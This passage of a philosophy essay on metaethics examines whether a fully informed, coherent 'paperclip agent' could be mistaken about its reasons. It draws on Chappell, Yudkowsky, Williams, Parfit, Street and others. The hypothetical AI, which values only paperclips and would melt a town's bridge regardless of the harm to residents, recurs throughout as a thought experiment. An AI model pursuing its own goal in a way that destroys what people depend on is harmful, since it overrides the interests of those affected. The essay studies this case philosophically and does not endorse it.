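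The paperclip agent rejects all of them. It can't defend this by pointing out that it is not a being like us, because it also has opinions about how humans should treat each other. It thinks there is no reason against humiliating someone for pleasure unless doing so results in fewer paperclips.

Much of the criticism of Cuneo and Shafer-Landau concerns the error theorist, who also rejects every fixed point. Ingram (2015), in *The Moral Fixed Points*, argues that the error theorist may understand moral concepts as well as realists do. She may start with the same moral intuitions as everyone else, look for a theory that vindicates them, and give them up only after finding that every such theory requires facts she can't believe in. Her dispute with realists is about what the world contains.

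Evers and Streumer (2016), in *Are the Moral Fixed Points Conceptual Truths?*, object to the argument with an analogy. A Christian might think that no faith counts as Christianity unless it teaches that God rewards benevolence. This would not make it a conceptual truth that God rewards benevolence, since it is not a conceptual truth that God exists. At most, it is a conceptual truth that *if* God rewards anything, he rewards benevolence. Similarly, the concept of wrongness implies at most that *if* anything is wrong, recreational slaughter is wrong. An error theorist can accept this, because she thinks that nothing is wrong.

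Their reply helps the error theorist but not the paperclip agent. Suppose the agent says that it is morally wrong to unbend a paperclip and that there is nothing wrong with slaughtering people for fun. Because it thinks *something* is wrong, it rejects even the conditional claim that if anything is wrong, slaughtering people for fun is. If such conditional claims are conceptual truths, the agent has not understood the concept of moral wrongness.

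Evers and Streumer also describe an "anti-moralist", who has the concept WRONG<sub>anti</sub>. He avoids whatever he judges to be wrong<sub>anti</sub> and blames people who do it, but he takes it to be a conceptual truth that stopping a recreational slaughter is wrong<sub>anti</sub>. When we say that he should be guided by WRONG, he answers that we should<sub>anti</sub> be guided by WRONG<sub>anti</sub>, and neither side can take the argument further.

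Chappell can break this deadlock by denying that "should" and "should<sub>anti</sub>" express different concepts. If the anti-moralist uses "should<sub>anti</sub>" to decide what to do, he is thinking about what he should do, and he can be wrong about it. But Chappell can say this only if "should" has no fixed points of its own that the anti-moralist rejects.

### Williamson's fox sceptic

Timothy Williamson denies that understanding a word ever requires accepting particular claims that contain it. In *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), he imagines a native English speaker who rejects the sentence "Every vixen is a vixen." This man thinks that a sentence beginning with "every" is true only if there is at least one thing of the kind in question. He has also read on the internet that there are no foxes and that a secret agency planted the evidence for them, so he concludes that it is not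 true that every vixen is a vixen. He is wrong about foxes, and probably about logic, but he speaks English as well as his neighbours do, so we would try to change his mind rather than teach him what "every" means.

If someone can understand "Every vixen is a vixen" and reject it, someone can presumably understand "Recreational slaughter is wrong" and reject that. In *Moral Anti-Exceptionalism*, Williamson (2021) argues that we should expect normative language to work like the rest of language until someone shows that it doesn't. He gives the example of a speaker who learns the words "furze" and "gorse" at different times of year. She may understand both by normal standards without realising that they name the same plant.

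This is a strong objection to the claim that any *one* fixed point is compulsory. It is weaker against the claim that a thinker must accept some of them, since a thinker might be able to reject any one without being able to reject them all. The fox sceptic agrees with his neighbours about nearly everything else. He also belongs to their linguistic community, which is a large part of Williamson's explanation of why he means what they mean. A paperclip agent could belong to our linguistic community if it had learned English from us, but not if it had never met us.

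Williamson also accepts a form of charity. According to Dogramaci, Williamson thinks the right interpretation of a person is the one that, within certain constraints, attributes the most knowledge to them. So it isn't clear that he would allow a thinker to have a concept and know nothing by means of it.

### Wrongness and reasons

Limits on content are more plausible for the concept of moral wrongness than for the concept of what there is most reason to do. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau come close to saying so when they discuss immoralists, such as Nietzsche in some moods, who celebrate cruelty and despise compassion. They think that an immoralist who calls recreational slaughter "admirable" either has made a conceptual error or is not using the word in a moral sense. In the second case, they say, we can usually still disagree with him about what we have most reason to do, without either side necessarily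 making a conceptual error. Chappell needs little more than this, as long as he states his claim in terms of reasons and not moral wrongness.

They also ask, but don't try to answer, why we should follow morality and not "schmorality", a system that leaves out the fixed points. This is a question about what we have reason to do. If our concept of a reason guaranteed that there were reasons to follow the fixed points, the question would be as silly as asking whether bachelors are married. But it seems serious, and people who have answered it badly, such as egoists, seem to have understood it.

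Street goes further in a line that Cuneo and Shafer-Landau quote: "for all our bare normative concepts tell us, survival might be bad". They reject this for moral concepts, but it is much easier to accept for the concept of a reason. We use that concept to weigh morality against self-interest, friendship, art and everything else that might matter, so it can't determine in advance which of these things matter.

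Dogramaci would resist this contrast because he thinks his discussion of morality applies to all normative judgments. Following Foot, he holds that someone who refuses to draw normative conclusions from facts in the ways we do has not grasped our normative concepts. Human disagreements about reasons are also never as wide as our disagreement with the paperclip agent. Even an egoist agrees with us that his own pain matters. So examples from human life show that people who share the concept of a reason can disagree widely, but not that their disagreement can be unlimited.

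The example of the hand-clasper suggests a way to look for such a limit. When Foot asks him what the point of clasping is, he has no answer, and this makes us doubt that he is making a moral judgment. If we ask the paperclip agent what the point of paperclips is, it can say only that they are worth making for their own sake. But we too run out of answers if someone keeps asking why pleasure or friendship is worth having. We find it natural to stop there because we care about these things, and the agent would find it just as natural to stop at paperclips. Its answer may baffle us more because of what we care about than because of our concept of a reason.

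### What the agent has to share with us

Even if the agent can reject all our goals, it can't reject everything we think about reasons. Suppose it judged that it had conclusive reason to make paperclips, knew it could do so only by melting steel, and judged at the same time that it had no reason to melt steel. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau report that Street, who allows that survival might be bad, would not count the agent as making a normative judgment. She thinks taking the necessary means to one's ends is part of what it is to reason about what to do.

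The agent must mostly follow this rule, but Williamson's example suggests that it need not believe the rule. A philosopher who writes a paper denying that we have reason to take the means to our ends might still buy a stamp to post the paper.

The agent must also respond to evidence in roughly the way we do. According to Rationality-Max, what a thinker believes depends on what it would be reasonable to believe on its evidence. If the agent's opinions were not intelligibly connected to what it saw and heard, we could not say that it had beliefs about the bridge, let alone about whether to melt it. Kyriacou's *From Moral Fixed Points to Epistemic Fixed Points* extends Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's idea to norms for belief. An agent that shares none of our goals might well accept such fixed points, because it could not make many paperclips without well-founded beliefs about steel.

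Taking means to its ends and responding to evidence are not enough to give an agent the concept of a reason, since a planner that merely calculates how to get the most paperclips does both. But these shared abilities do mean that the paperclip agent and the human can agree about a good deal. Both accept that there is a reason to leave the bridge standing if the town's survival is worth anything, and that there is most reason to melt it if paperclips are the only things worth having.

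Their disagreement about the bridge, and about almost everything else, comes from a single disagreement about what is worth having for its own sake. Similarly, two accountants who start with different opening balances will disagree about every later balance, even if they add and subtract in the same way. The number of verdicts on which two agents differ is therefore a poor measure of how differently they think about reasons.

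## What an agent can still get wrong when it knows all the facts about its desires

The human and the paperclip agent disagree about what is worth having for its own sake. According to step 4 of Chappell's argument, facts about their desires do not settle which of them is right. Whether this is a problem for Yudkowsky depends on what sort of mistake an agent can still make when it knows all those facts.

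### Four kinds of mistake

| What the mistake is about | Example | Would knowing every empirical fact remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| The world | The paperclip agent thinks the bridge contains more steel than it does | Yes |
| One's own desires | A student thinks she wants to be a doctor, but she only wants to please her parents | Yes |
| What one's values imply | A Pebblesorter, who cares only about prime-numbered heaps, builds a heap of 1957 | No |
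| Whether one's values are the right ones | The paperclip agent thinks only paperclips are worth having, and other things are too | No, if this kind of mistake is possible |

Yudkowsky can allow for every mistake in the table except a mistake about whether one's values are right. Chappell needs that one.

Suppose a Pebblesorter has a complete description of its own brain. It has read that it approves of a heap unless the pebbles would fill a rectangle with at least two rows and two columns. It feels sure that a heap of 1957 pebbles is correct, and the description confirms that it feels sure.

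To find out whether it is right, the Pebblesorter has to do some arithmetic. If 1957 is the product of two smaller numbers, one of them must be 44 or less, because 45 times 45 is 2025. So the Pebblesorter can divide 1957 by each prime number in turn, and stop after 43 if none of them divides it evenly.

| Divide 1957 by | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 11 | 13 | 17 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 7 | 2 | 0 |

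The heap of 1957 pebbles divides into 19 rows of 103, so it is incorrect by the Pebblesorter's own standard. The description of the Pebblesorter's brain doesn't include this fact. Two Pebblesorters could each have a full description of the other's brain and still disagree about the heap, and one of them would be wrong. So Yudkowsky can accept that two agents might know all about each other's desires and one might still be mistaken.

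Chappell's wording makes this a little less clear, because he supposed that the two sides knew each other's dispositions as well as their desires. The Pebblesorter is disposed to give up its heap of 1957 pebbles if someone puts a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19. If it knew how it would respond to every possible argument, it could predict that it would reject 1957 without doing any division. For human beings, such knowledge would reveal almost everything that Yudkowsky thinks "right" refers to. It might still fall short, because brains are unreliable. A Pebblesorter might keep approving of an enormous heap, whatever anyone showed it, because it always lost count. Yudkowsky identifies rightness with a procedure and not with any brain that carries it out, so he can say that this Pebblesorter is wrong too.

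### Adding perfect reasoning

Chappell replied by imagining agents who are logically omniscient, meaning that they know everything that follows from what they know. A logically omniscient Pebblesorter would see immediately that 1957 is 19 times 103. If "correct" refers to having a prime number of pebbles, it would then have nothing left to get wrong, since asking whether prime-numbered heaps are correct would be asking whether they are prime-numbered. With perfect reasoning, the paperclip agent would also know how to cut a sheet of steel with the least waste, which it might not know otherwise.

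Incoherent values don't make mistakes possible either. When a person's values are too incoherent to settle whether her word "right" applies in some case, she can't be wrong about that case, because there is no correct answer.

So step 4 has to mean that the facts about the desires, and everything that follows from those facts, do not settle who is right. Yudkowsky must reject this whenever the speakers' values are coherent.

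Chappell also objects that, on Yudkowsky's account, an agent could be certain its fundamental values were right. Assuming that the agent reasons perfectly doesn't answer this objection. Someone lost in a forest who says "I am here" can't be mistaken, because "here" refers to wherever she is, but she still doesn't know where that is. Similarly, on Yudkowsky's account, an agent that says "my fundamental values are right" can't be mistaken, because "right" refers to whatever those values favour.

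Yudkowsky can accept the comparison. The lost walker is really worried about where she is, and he can say that when we doubt our values, we are really worried about what they are and what they imply. Chappell thinks we have a further worry, which would remain after we found out. Another participant in the 2011 exchange, who was unsure that morality was objective, also reported being able to question whether our ideally extrapolated values would be on the right track. This participant thought that allowing for that question would mean retreating quite a bit from Yudkowsky's position.

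A defender might say, as Dogramaci does, that the values of a whole community fix the reference. An individual could then have fundamentally mistaken values, but the community would be as safe from error as the individual was on the original view.

### What we would want if we knew more

Some philosophers explain value by appealing to someone who makes no mistakes of fact or reasoning. On an *ideal-observer theory*, an act is right if a fully informed and impartial observer would approve of it. On an *ideal-adviser theory*, what is good for you is what you would want for yourself if you were fully informed and reasoned well. Suppose a hiker wants to drink from a stream because she doesn't know there is a dead sheep further up. Her informed self would want her not to drink.

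The adviser is the hiker's informed self, and her wishes have to concern the hiker as she actually is. If the hiker knew every path on the mountain, she would not need a map, but she would still want her actual self, who doesn't know the paths, to carry one.

Ord's summary of Yudkowsky's view was close to an ideal-adviser theory of what one should do, but such a theory differs from Yudkowsky's own account in the bridge case. On an ideal-adviser theory, the agent's reasons depend on what the agent would want if it were fully informed, no matter who is talking about them. The agent already knows the relevant facts and wants paperclips, so it has most reason to melt the bridge, and the human is wrong to deny this. On Yudkowsky's account, the human's denial is true because her values fix what her words refer to. An ideal-adviser theorist can therefore accept step 3, that the two verdicts contradict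 each other, and reject step 4.

Ideal-adviser theorists have to say which changes make an adviser ideal, and more information is not always an improvement. A medical student who pictures digestion in detail at every meal may lose her appetite, but this doesn't show that eating is bad for her. The theorist could require the adviser to respond to information *as one should*, but that relies on the kind of normative notion the theory was supposed to explain.

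Chappell also applies Moore's open-question argument to these theories. Suppose "good" meant "what I would want if I were fully informed". Then asking "I would want this if I were fully informed, but is it good?" would be like asking whether an unmarried man is a bachelor. But it seems to be a real question, so the two expressions apparently don't mean the same thing.

In the heap of pebbles example, a competent speaker can ask whether 19 times 103 is 1957, although arithmetic settles the answer. So being able to ask whether our ideal selves would want what is good doesn't show that reasoning couldn't settle the question. Chappell's argument works only if the question stays open for someone who has finished reasoning.

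Our attempts to imagine an ideally informed person may mislead us. If I imagine my ideally informed self approving of cruelty, I may suspect that something went wrong, perhaps that he missed an argument or became callous. I am then doubting whether he is ideal, and an ideal-adviser theorist can share that doubt. This explains many of our doubts about whether we have reason to do what our ideal selves approve of, though it is less convincing for someone who says she has set all such suspicions aside and still wonders.

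### Egan's argument about fundamental error

The expressivist Simon Blackburn explains doubt in a similar way. His project, which he calls *quasi-realism*, is to show that expressivists can still say what ordinary people and realists say about morality, including "I might be mistaken".

Quasi-realists often rely on a deflationary view of truth, as Golub does. But Gamester (2021) points out in *Fallibility without Facts* that this view doesn't help to explain doubt. If I think that eating meat is wrong, the view lets me add that this is a *fact*, but it doesn't explain what I would be thinking if I wondered whether the facts were otherwise.

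Blackburn's 1998 explanation starts from qualities he admires, such as information, imagination and coherence. He knows that other people form bad opinions because they lack these qualities, and he thinks it would be "unpardonably smug" to assume that he never does. To worry that one of my opinions is mistaken is, roughly, to worry that I would give it up if I improved in these ways.

Andy Egan argues in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007) that this explains many of our worries but not the worry that we are fundamentally wrong. He calls a belief *stable* if the believer would keep it through every change they endorsed as an improvement. His definition doesn't specify when the believer has to endorse the change. Ridge argues in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken* (2015) that the believer should have to endorse each change at the time it happens, because someone whose belief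 is stable in this sense has no rational way to give it up.

Egan's argument relies on three claims, which Bex-Priestley (2018), in *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism*, sets out:

1. There is no kind of moral error that other people can make but that I can know, without investigation, that I am immune to.
2. People's stable moral beliefs can be mistaken.
3. If Blackburn is right, I can know without investigation that my own stable moral beliefs are not mistaken.

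A belief is stable if no change that its holder would regard as an improvement would lead them to give it up. Suppose the paperclip agent's belief that only paperclips are worth making is stable. The human can still think it is mistaken, because she admires qualities, such as sympathy, that the agent would not regard as improvements. But if Blackburn is right, she can't think that a belief of her own is both stable and mistaken, because to worry that it is mistaken is to worry that some improvement would make her give it up. If the agent were an expressivist, it could think that her belief was both stable and mistaken.

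This is like Chappell's objection to Yudkowsky. But on Yudkowsky's account, neither the human nor the agent can be fundamentally mistaken, because they are talking about different things, whereas on Blackburn's, each thinks the other's verdict about the bridge is false.

Blackburn replied in 2009 that Egan had confused two principles. Blackburn accepts that a belief is true if nothing that *is* an improvement would undermine it. Egan's argument depends on a different principle, that a belief is true if nothing the believer could *recognise* as an improvement would undermine it. Blackburn rejects this one because a human believer could have a defect that keeps her from recognising a real improvement.

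Sebastian Köhler objected that Blackburn still hadn't described the state of mind of someone who thinks, "My belief is stable, but it might be mistaken." The changes I approve of are the ones I regard as improvements, so if I think this, I seem to believe both that my belief would survive those changes and that it might not.

Ridge defends expressivists by distinguishing "would" from "could". I can believe that no improvement *would* change my mind and admit that one *could*, just as I can believe that the sun will rise tomorrow and allow a tiny chance that it won't. Only someone completely certain that her belief was stable would contradict herself by admitting that it could change, and Ridge thinks such certainty is smug whether or not expressivism is true.

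Bex-Priestley answers that the problem still arises for people who are not certain of anything. I can ask what would follow if one of my beliefs were stable without knowing whether it is. An expressivist has to say that, necessarily, if it is stable, it is true, whereas a realist can deny this. Bex-Priestley is willing to accept this consequence. An expressivist can doubt any of her opinions, including the ones she holds most firmly, but she can't coherently think that her false opinions are beyond correction. He even counts this as an advantage, because a realist who thinks she might be cut off from the moral truth has to explain why she trusts her own values.

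Other expressivists have given different answers. Beddor, in *Fallibility for Expressivists*, takes "I might be mistaken" to express moral uncertainty and tries to explain what that uncertainty is. Gamester finds the earlier replies inadequate and appeals to indeterminacy where reasonable outlooks disagree fundamentally. If the human's outlook and the paperclip agent's were both reasonable, there would presumably be no definite answer about which was correct.

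Bex-Priestley is probably right that most people get by without thinking that they might be wrong beyond correction. But the paperclip agent makes that thought hard to avoid. The human sees an agent that is informed, coherent and, in her opinion, hopelessly wrong, and she may naturally wonder whether she is in the same position. Chappell's remark that one *or both* might be wrong seems to include this possibility. Expressivism can allow that the human and the agent contradict each other, but it has more difficulty allowing that either could doubt itself in this way.

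### What we can't deduce may still depend on the natural facts

Suppose Chappell is right that someone who knew all about the desires and reasoned perfectly could still wonder who was right about the bridge. This would establish step 4 on its weaker reading. It would not establish the stronger reading he needs, that the desires don't determine who was right.

Gibbard's argument relies on the principle that what one ought to do can't vary unless the non-normative facts do. Most philosophers accept this principle, and it could be true even if nobody could deduce from a description of the bridge, the town and the agent whether to melt the bridge.

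Frank Jackson's *knowledge argument* in the philosophy of mind concerns a similar gap. Jackson imagined a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. If she does, the argument goes, then some facts are not physical.

Many physicalists, who think that all facts are physical, reply that she gains a new concept, not knowledge of a new fact. She can now think of a certain brain state the way people who have been in it do. She couldn't have deduced this in the room because she lacked the concept. Philosophers call this reply the *phenomenal concept strategy*.

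Yetter-Chappell and Yetter Chappell (2013), in *Mind-body meets metaethics*, compare such arguments with arguments against moral naturalism. (The second author is the Chappell who objected to Yudkowsky.) They ask whether there is a moral version of the knowledge argument and how it would be related to Moore's. In the case of the bridge, it might go like this:

1. The human and the paperclip agent know every natural fact about the bridge, the town and their own desires.
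2. Neither of them can deduce from those facts alone what there is most reason to do.
3. So what there is most reason to do is a further fact, which is not a natural one.

A naturalist can accept the first two claims and deny that the third follows. "Most reason" may be another way of thinking about a natural property that both already know about. Yetter-Chappell and Yetter Chappell call this kind of reply the *moral concept strategy*. They suggest it is the naturalist's most promising response to these arguments, including the one from Moral Twin Earth, but add that significant challenges remain.

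The relation between water and H2O is not a close enough model for the relation between reasons and natural facts. Someone who knew all the chemistry, and knew how people used the word "water", could work out that water is H2O. But if no amount of reasoning leads from the natural facts to what there is reason to do, a naturalist has to explain why. In the case of colour, the explanation is that one has to see red to have the relevant concept. For reasons, the most promising explanation is their connection with intention. Someone who has finished describing an act still has to decide whether to do it, and a judgment about what there is most reason to do settles that decision in a way that no description does.

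A subjectivist can use this strategy as easily as any other naturalist. Perhaps what there is most reason for the agent to do is the same thing as what would best serve its desires, although no one could deduce this. Yudkowsky could use the strategy too, but he would have to give up his claim that our doubts would disappear if we could write out our values in full. He would also still have to explain how two speakers with different values could contradict each other.

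### Parfit's fact-stating argument

Parfit tried to show that naturalism leaves out some of the facts themselves, and not just one way of thinking about them. Chappell discusses this attempt in *Information and Parfit's Fact Stating Argument* (2015). Parfit begins with three claims:

- Shakespeare is Shakespeare.
- Shakespeare and the writer of *Hamlet* are the same person.
- Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet*.

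"Shakespeare is Shakespeare" and "Shakespeare and the writer of *Hamlet* are the same person" state the same fact in what Parfit calls the *referential* sense, because both are about one man being identical to himself. They state different facts in the *informational* sense, because we can learn that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* only from the second.

Suppose a subjectivist says that being what there is most reason to do is the same property as being what best serves the agent's desires. In the referential sense, this states only that a property is identical to itself. But the subjectivist means to tell us something important about what to do. The claim about Shakespeare is informative because it connects him with a further property, having written *Hamlet*. Parfit thinks the subjectivist's claim could give us normative information only by connecting serving the agent's desires with a further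 property, which would have to be normative. The subjectivist has denied that there is any such property.

A naturalist might answer that the further property could be a natural one, as writing *Hamlet* is. For example, we might learn from the claim that serving our desires is what we are looking for when we deliberate. Parfit could reply that this is information about our psychology, and that we can still ask whether we are looking for the right thing.

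Mark Schroeder gave a different answer to a related objection of Parfit's. He suggested that being weighty is a further normative property, and that when we say someone has a reason, we usually imply that it is fairly weighty. Chappell points out that a speaker can cancel this implication. If I say, "You have a reason to go, though perhaps a very weak one," I still seem to have told you something normative.

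The naturalist's best reply is probably that a claim can give new information without introducing a new property. On the moral concept strategy, the subjectivist's claim is informative because it connects two ways of thinking about one property, only one of which settles what to do. Parfit would say this explains why the claim *seems* informative but doesn't identify any normative information in it. The dispute then depends on whether learning what to do must consist in learning that something has a certain property. Expressivists also deny that it must.

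Even if Parfit's argument succeeds, it doesn't exclude every form of subjectivism. Someone could hold that being a reason is a non-natural property and that only considerations connected with an agent's desires ever have it. This person would accept the subjectivist's principle linking reasons to desires and agree with Parfit that it states a further fact. To argue against this view, Chappell has to show that a fully informed and completely coherent agent can want something it has no reason to want.

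## Whether a fully coherent agent can have desires it has reason not to have

The paperclip agent has no relevant false beliefs, and its desires don't conflict. If it has a reason to spare the bridge for the town's sake, that reason can't come from anything it already cares about. Many philosophers think no one can have a reason of that kind. Bernard Williams gave the best-known argument for this view in *Internal and external reasons* (1979).

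### Williams on gin and petrol

Williams starts from the simple theory that people have a reason to do whatever would satisfy one of their desires. Suppose a man wants a gin and tonic and thinks the bottle in front of him contains gin, but it contains petrol. He wants to drink what is in the bottle, so on the simple theory he has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it. Williams finds it more natural to say that the man only thinks he has a reason. His false belief explains why he pours the drink, but a desire that depends on a false belief gives him no reason to act.

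Williams therefore holds that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from his existing motives could motivate him to do it. Deliberation includes much more than finding means to ends. Someone who wants an entertaining evening has to decide what would make it entertaining, and someone with conflicting aims has to decide which matters more to him. A person who vividly imagines what a plan would involve may lose his desire to carry it out, or discover a new desire. A person's existing motives can include loyalties, emotional reactions and unselfish projects.

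On this account, the paperclip agent could be wrong about its reasons. If the bridge were timber painted to look like steel, the agent would have no reason to put it in a furnace. But the bridge is steel, and the agent knows it. It can imagine in detail how people would reach the hospital without the bridge, but this won't appeal to any motive it has. So it has a reason to melt the bridge and no reason to spare it, except insofar as the town is useful for making paperclips.

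Williams admits that no sharp boundary separates rational thought from "inspiration and conversion". If a person came to care about a distant town after reading a novel, it might be hard to say whether he had deliberated or been converted. This vagueness matters little for an agent with only one desire, because it has no half-formed sympathy that a novel could strengthen.

Like an ideal-adviser theorist, Williams can accept step 3 of Chappell's argument but would reject step 4, because he thinks the agent's own motives determine what it has reason to do.

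### Owen Wingrave and the army

In a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family urge him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and no amount of deliberation from his present motives would make him want to join. If his family still say there is a reason for him to join, they are claiming that he has what Williams calls an *external* reason. Williams argues that there are none:

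1. If something is a reason for Owen to act, he must be able to act for that reason, and it must then help to explain what he does.
2. An external reason can't explain Owen's action by itself, because it would exist even if he had no motive to act on it. He would also have to believe in it.
3. Owen's family might talk him into this belief with moving rhetoric, but that wouldn't show that they were right. He would have to acquire the belief and the new motive by deliberating correctly.
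4. So the claim that Owen has an external reason implies that rational deliberation would motivate him to join, whatever motives he started with.
5. But deliberation has to start from some motive. If one of Owen's motives could lead him to want to join, his reason would be internal. If none could, rational deliberation would not motivate him.

Williams concludes that statements about external reasons are false, incoherent or misleading ways of saying something else. We may still correctly call a person cruel or selfish. But Williams thinks we are bluffing if we add that the person is *irrational* to ignore a reason unconnected with their motives.

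The argument depends on what it means to deliberate correctly. If it means getting the facts right and removing conflicts among one's aims, the paperclip agent can deliberate perfectly without caring about the town. But someone who believes in external reasons may think correct deliberation also includes recognising what is worth wanting. On that view, an agent that deliberated correctly would come to care about the town, whatever it wanted before. Williams asks how this could be a rational process when it doesn't start from any of the agent's motives. His opponents can answer that he assumes every rational change of motive must start from an earlier motive.

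### Pain on a Tuesday

Parfit tried to find cases in which lacking a desire seems irrational in itself. In one, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a man never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he cares about his pain as anyone would. But if he has to choose in advance between a pinprick on Wednesday and an operation without anaesthetic on Tuesday, he chooses the operation.

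Parfit stipulates that the man's indifference to pain on future Tuesdays is a bare fact about him and doesn't rest on a superstition about Tuesdays. The man prefers the agony only because it will come on a Tuesday, and Parfit thinks this is no reason to prefer it. Chappell, who quotes the passage in *Examples of Irrational Desires* (2007), adds that the preference is irrational because it makes an arbitrary distinction. The preference is still consistent, since someone could follow the rule "Avoid pain, except on future Tuesdays" without contradicting himself.

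Parfit later gave a simpler argument without the Tuesdays. As T. R. Edward reports it, Parfit imagines someone who doesn't care about future agony, claims that this person has a reason to avoid it, and points out that subjectivism about reasons implies otherwise. With its assumptions written out, the argument is this:

1. Someone who faces future agony has a reason to avoid it, whether or not she now cares about it.
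2. A person could fail to care about her future agony even after informed and coherent deliberation.
3. If all her reasons came from what she wants now, or would want after such deliberation, she would have no reason to avoid the agony.
4. So not all reasons come from such desires.

Williams would reject the first premise. He discusses a man who needs medicine but says he has no interest in his health. If the man really is indifferent, and his indifference rests on no false belief and would survive deliberation, Williams thinks he has no reason to take the medicine. But Williams adds that we hardly ever know all this about anyone, and that we usually suspect such a person wants to be well "at some level". This may explain part of the first premise's appeal, because when we try to imagine someone who doesn't care about agony, we may be imagining someone who hasn't thought about it properly.

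A subjectivist could instead say that future desires count too. When the agony comes, the person will desperately want it to stop, and perhaps that future desire gives her a reason now. This revision is sensible, but it does not meet Williams's condition, because she would have a reason now that none of her present motives could lead her to act on.

The revision also shows how much Parfit's cases differ from the bridge case. In both, the person who lacks the desire is the one who will suffer and will later wish they had chosen differently. The paperclip agent will never wish it had spared the bridge. Someone could accept everything Parfit says about agony and still deny that the agent has any reason to care about other people. To extend the argument to the bridge, Parfit needs the further claim that agony is worth preventing because of what it is like, regardless of who feels it. An egoist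 would reject this claim without contradicting himself.

### Street's coherent eccentrics

Sharon Street replied to Parfit in a 2009 paper, *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. She argues that the man looks much less irrational once we imagine him in vivid detail. Chappell sets out and answers her argument in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009).

Street distinguishes two ways of imagining the man. If he is indifferent only to *future* Tuesdays, his preferences change at midnight. On Monday he schedules an agonising operation for the next day to avoid a milder pain later in the week, and on Tuesday he tries to cancel it. It is almost as if a new person took over his body every Tuesday, and the man who had it on other days plotted against him. If something has gone wrong here, it may be that the Monday man is wronging the Tuesday man, not that he is irrational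 about his own future.

Street's other version of the man, Indy, is indifferent to pain on Tuesdays even while he is feeling it. Perhaps some bizarre evolutionary history has given his species a weekly cycle. On Tuesdays he feels detached from pain, as a Buddhist monk might while walking on hot coals, and doesn't suffer from it in the ordinary way. If he needs an operation without anaesthetic, Tuesday seems a very good day to have it.

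Indy is one of several agents Street imagines whose values are strange but perfectly coherent. The others include a coherent Caligula, someone devoted to counting blades of grass, and a hand-clasper like Foot's. Street holds that what an agent has reason to do depends on which of its value judgments would withstand scrutiny from its own point of view. The paperclip agent would fit into this group, and Street would say that it has most reason to melt the bridge.

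In 2006 Street also imagined whole communities that use different evaluative terms. According to *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), Timothy Williamson replies that her case doesn't show that both communities fail to express mind-independent truths, and that one community's terms may pick out more natural properties than the other's. The commentary accepts this but says the underlying problem is about action. Even if our word and the paperclip agent's both described something real, we would still have to decide which to act on.

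Chappell thinks that Indy is not the man Parfit had in mind. If someone locked Indy in a dungeon with no way of telling the time, he might notice one day that he had stopped minding pain, and infer that it was Tuesday. So his indifference doesn't depend on his believing it is Tuesday. He responds to a difference in how pain feels to him, which is an ordinary thing to care about.

To isolate indifference to Tuesdays as such, Chappell imagines a machine that can produce any experience, and offers a choice:

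- On Tuesday, the machine will give the man the full experience of intense suffering. It may first make him believe it is Wednesday, so that he can't detach himself from the pain.
- On Wednesday, the machine will give him moderate suffering.

If Indy chooses the moderate suffering, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all, but normally doesn't experience any. If he is truly indifferent to it, he will choose the intense suffering, and Chappell thinks his preference then looks as crazy as Parfit said it was.

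This is a good reply to Street's use of Indy, but it doesn't show that the man who chooses intense suffering is making a mistake. His preferences are still coherent, and Street can say that they seem crazy to us only because ours are so different. Chappell's evidence is that they still seem irrational once we fill in the details. That supports his claim about our concept, because we can understand the thought "His preferences are consistent, but he has every reason to dread Tuesday" without any sense that it misuses the word "reason", but it is weaker evidence that the thought is true.

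Street's method also works less well for the paperclip agent than for Indy. The details made Indy seem reasonable because they removed the suffering. But however fully we describe the paperclip agent, the townspeople will still lose their bridge and mind losing it. If we described the agent's outlook from the inside, with paperclips mattering to it as people matter to us, we would understand why it melts the bridge, but we might still think that it shouldn't.

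### Perfect reasoning from an absurd start

Chappell (2012), in *Knowing What Matters*, grants Street that there could be aliens who sincerely think pain is good in itself and find us bizarre for denying it. He thinks their view is structurally sound but wrong in substance, because some starting points are better than others.

He had supported this in 2008 with his example of an agent that revises its beliefs flawlessly but starts from "completely wacky priors", meaning that before it had any evidence, it held absurd opinions about what was likely. If such an agent is unreasonable, thinking well must require more than updating beliefs correctly and choosing effective means.

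Such an agent is easy to construct. Suppose it starts out 99% sure that the sun won't rise tomorrow. It gives 99% of the remaining 1% to the sun rising tomorrow but not the day after, and so on for each later day.

| First day without a sunrise | Probability at the start | Probability after a sunrise on every earlier day |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 99% | 99% |
| Day 2 | 0.99% | 99% |
| Day 3 | 0.0099% | 99% |

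When the sun rises on day 1, the agent rules out the first row, which leaves 1% of its original probability. Since 0.99% is 99% of that, it becomes 99% sure that the sun won't rise on day 2. The agent follows the rules of probability exactly, yet every evening it is almost certain that the sun won't rise again. Chappell's own example, the "counter-inductivist", is stranger still, because it treats each past sunrise as evidence *against* the next one.

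A subjectivist will point out that the sun keeps rising, so the sunrise agent has a long record of beliefs it can see were false, whereas nothing that happens will ever show the paperclip agent that it wanted the wrong thing. This difference is important, but it doesn't fully explain why the sunrise agent is unreasonable. By that agent's own rules, yesterday's mistake is no reason to expect a sunrise tomorrow. If we say that it ought to learn from its record, we are criticising its starting point, which subjectivists say we can't do with desires. They can treat beliefs and desires differently, but they have to say why, and the paperclip agent's coherence isn't enough to justify the difference.

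Chappell also sketches how anyone could know that their starting point was a good one. He suggests that there is a fact about which psychologies are "fitting". An agent with a fitting psychology expects the future to resemble the past, takes pain to be bad unless it finds grounds to think otherwise, and wants whatever is worth wanting. Evolution or another natural process could produce such an agent, and its true beliefs about what matters could count as knowledge even if it couldn't prove them to someone with a different psychology. This also suggests a reply to Williams. An external reason for the paperclip agent to spare the bridge would be one that moves an agent with a fitting psychology, even if the paperclip agent could never get from wanting paperclips to caring about towns by reasoning.

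Chappell rejects Street's comparison between having the right values and winning a lottery. We should give every lottery ticket the same odds because a chance process picks the winner. No chance process decided whether pain is good or bad, so he sees no need to treat the two as equally likely. A critic could call it unreasonable, though not incoherent, for him to trust his own values in this way. Chappell replies that this criticism appeals to a mind-independent standard for beliefs, so no one can use it to refute realism.

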